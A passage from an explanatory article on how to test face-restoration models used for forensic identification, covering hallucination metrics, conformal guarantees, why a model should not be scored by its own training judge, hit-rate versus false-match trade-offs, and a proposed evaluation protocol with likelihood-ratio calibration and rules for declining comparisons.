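*Hallucination Score* has another weakness as a measure of reliability for identification. It asks GPT-4o to compare the input, the output and the true image, and treats a difference from the true image as serious only if a person would notice that something looks wrong. Under that definition, a distorted mouth is a bad error but a natural-looking mole in the wrong place may hardly count, even though the mole could be worse for identification.

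Developing better scores also requires examples in which the invented details are already marked. *HalluGen* calls this problem circular because the marking requires experts, who are expensive and often disagree.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to limit the average error on new ones. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use it to mark which parts of an enlarged image a viewer can trust. Their program runs a restorer several times and trusts the pixels that vary less than a threshold. To choose the threshold, it takes n calibration images with known originals, finds the worst error in the trusted part of each, and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

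(sum of the worst errors + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the average error the user will tolerate. The 3 is the largest possible error on the team's scale, included in case the new image has an error that large. With α = 0.1, the user needs at least 29 calibration images even if the restorer makes no mistakes.

Adame and colleagues tested the method on high-resolution photographs of subjects such as landscapes, buildings and food. The average error stayed just below the chosen limit. When they measured error by human annotations of visible differences, the method marked large parts of the images as untrustworthy.

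This approach can handle a restoration model that is consistently wrong, as long as it makes the same mistakes on the calibration images. The threshold then drops until the program marks very little of the image as reliable. A warning to ignore the mouth could be more useful to an examiner than a quality score for the whole face.

But the guarantee is an average over many images. Suppose the user accepts visible errors in the trusted area of up to 10% of images, and 5% of the calibration faces have very dark skin. The restorer could make such an error on all of those faces and no others, and the overall rate of 5% would still be within the limit. Calibrating separately for each skin tone would fix this if the agency had enough photographs of each.

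The new image must also come from the same kind of source as the calibration images, so a threshold set on shrunken portraits guarantees nothing about night-time CCTV. Some calibration images may break this condition because they were in the restorer's training data. If 100 out of 1,000 come from a different source in this or another way, the limit on the average error provably rises by about 11%. The guarantee covers colours or visible differences, so it doesn't limit how often a recognition system will match the face to the wrong person.

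### Why the training judge shouldn't score the test

Developers often train a restorer to score well on a recognition system and then use the same system to show that the restorer works. GFPGAN's developers did this with ArcFace. An embedding is so much smaller than an image that many changes to the image can raise the similarity score without making the face more like the person's, and training rewards these changes as well as real improvements.

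*VHA* shows how large the effect can be. Its developers also built VHA+, a small network that predicts VHA scores quickly, and used it to train a super-resolution model called VOSR to produce less invented detail. They then scored VOSR with both VHA and VHA+, where lower scores are better.

| Test images and measure | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSR, VHA+ (used in training) | 0.928 | 0.641 | 31% |
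| RealSR, VHA | 1.019 | 0.949 | 7% |
| DRealSR, VHA+ (used in training) | 0.978 | 0.647 | 34% |
| DRealSR, VHA | 0.752 | 0.716 | 5% |

VHA and VHA+ are supposed to measure the same thing, and both agree with people's ratings about equally well. Yet the improvement is more than four times as large on VHA+, the measure used in training. VHA is not fully independent either, because VHA+ was trained to imitate it.

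A fair test of a restored face should therefore use a recognition system with a different design, trained on different photographs. An agency should also test the system it uses, since that system will produce its candidates. In that test, it should count correct and false matches among people whose identities it knows, rather than rely on higher similarity scores alone.

### How a higher hit rate can make a search worse

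Suppose an agency searches a gallery of 100,000 people that contains the true mate, and the system returns everyone above a threshold. With the original image, the system finds the true mate 30% of the time and has a false match rate of 0.01%. With the restored image, the hit rate rises to 50% and the false match rate to 0.05%. In this invented example, reporting only the hit rate would hide a fivefold increase in the false match rate.

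| | Original image | Restored image |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the true mate | 30% | 50% |
| False match rate | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Expected true matches | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected false matches among 99,999 others | About 10 | About 50 |
| True mate's share of expected matches | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Restoration found two thirds more true mates but produced five times as many false matches, so each match is only about a third as likely to be the right person. The original image produces about 33 innocent candidates for every true mate, while each extra true mate found through restoration comes with about 200 more innocent candidates. A press release could truthfully report the increase in true mates without mentioning that matches had become less reliable.

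The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false match rate, so it falls from 3,000 to 1,000. Even 3,000 is weak with 99,999 other people to consider, because the odds that a match is the true mate are 3,000 to 99,999, or about 1 to 33. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, the probability that a match is the true mate falls to about 0.5% after restoration.

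The agency could also have raised its hit rate without restoration, by lowering the threshold for the original image. For a fair comparison, it should set a separate threshold for each kind of image so that both have the same false match rate. If searches then find the right person 40% of the time with restored faces and 30% with the originals, restoration has helped. If the rate with restored faces is only 25%, the apparent gain came from accepting more candidates as matches.

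### A test protocol

A useful test starts with faces that were small or blurred when the camera captured them and whose identities the testers know for certain. An agency could film volunteers with the cameras it normally gets footage from, or use old cases in which other evidence established who was in the picture. The gallery photographs should be from a different day. None of the people should be public figures or appear in the restorer's training data, and some of those in the test images should have no photograph in the gallery.

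Each probe image should go through the system in at least three versions: unaltered, restored, and interpolated to the same size as the restored one. Face detection and alignment should be the same for all three. If the restored version beats the interpolated one but not the unaltered one, the agency should use the unaltered image. Human examiners need a picture large enough to look at, so interpolation is the natural baseline for them.

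Because the testers run the same probes through every version, they can count how many faces restoration fixes and how many it spoils. If it fixes 55 out of 1,000 and spoils 45, the net gain of 10 could easily be due to chance.

Testers should report the hit rate and the false match rate at the same threshold, and should set that threshold using faces of people who are not in the test. To show with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below 0.01%, a test needs about 30,000 comparisons between different people without a single false match. It needs more if the same faces appear repeatedly, because one person who looks like many others can produce many false matches.

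If the restorer can give different results for the same image, the testers should run it about ten times on each face, with settings chosen in advance, and keep every output. They should report how often the top candidate changes between runs and how often all the outputs match the same wrong person. The second figure is needed because consistent errors don't show up as variation between outputs.

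Reports should also give results separately by skin tone and by resolution, measured as the number of pixels between the pupils in the original. People should judge skin tone from good photographs, because restoration may have changed it. Estimates from small groups will be imprecise. With 30 people of one skin tone at one resolution, a hit rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

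For evidence, the testers should convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios, using pairs of similar quality and fitting restored and original images separately. Forensic scientists often check such ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-person pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the system gives each pair. The formula gives 1 for a system that always outputs a ratio of 1, which supports neither conclusion. A good system has a value close to 0, and a system with a value above 1 is worse than none. Confident mistakes raise the value sharply. For example, a ratio of 1,000 for two different people adds about 10 to the sum for different-person pairs.

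Finally, the agency needs a rule for declining to answer. When Idiap shrank faces to 14 pixels or fewer, every system it tested rejected more than 90% of true pairs at the chosen threshold, and the researchers judged comparisons between groups at those sizes uninformative. An agency could likewise refuse to use a restored face if the original is smaller or more damaged than anything in its test, if restoration did not outperform the direct feed on similar images, or if repeated restorations of the same image match different people.

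An agency should fix its rule for when to decline a comparison before looking at a case, and report how often the rule applies. Suppose a system that answers all 1,000 probes gets 500 right, and a more cautious version answers 200 and gets 180 right. The error rate among the probes answered falls from 50% to 10%, but 320 correct identifications are lost. The agency should check whether it declines more often for some skin tones than for others. It should record a refusal as "no comparison made", so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence that the suspect was not the person in the footage.
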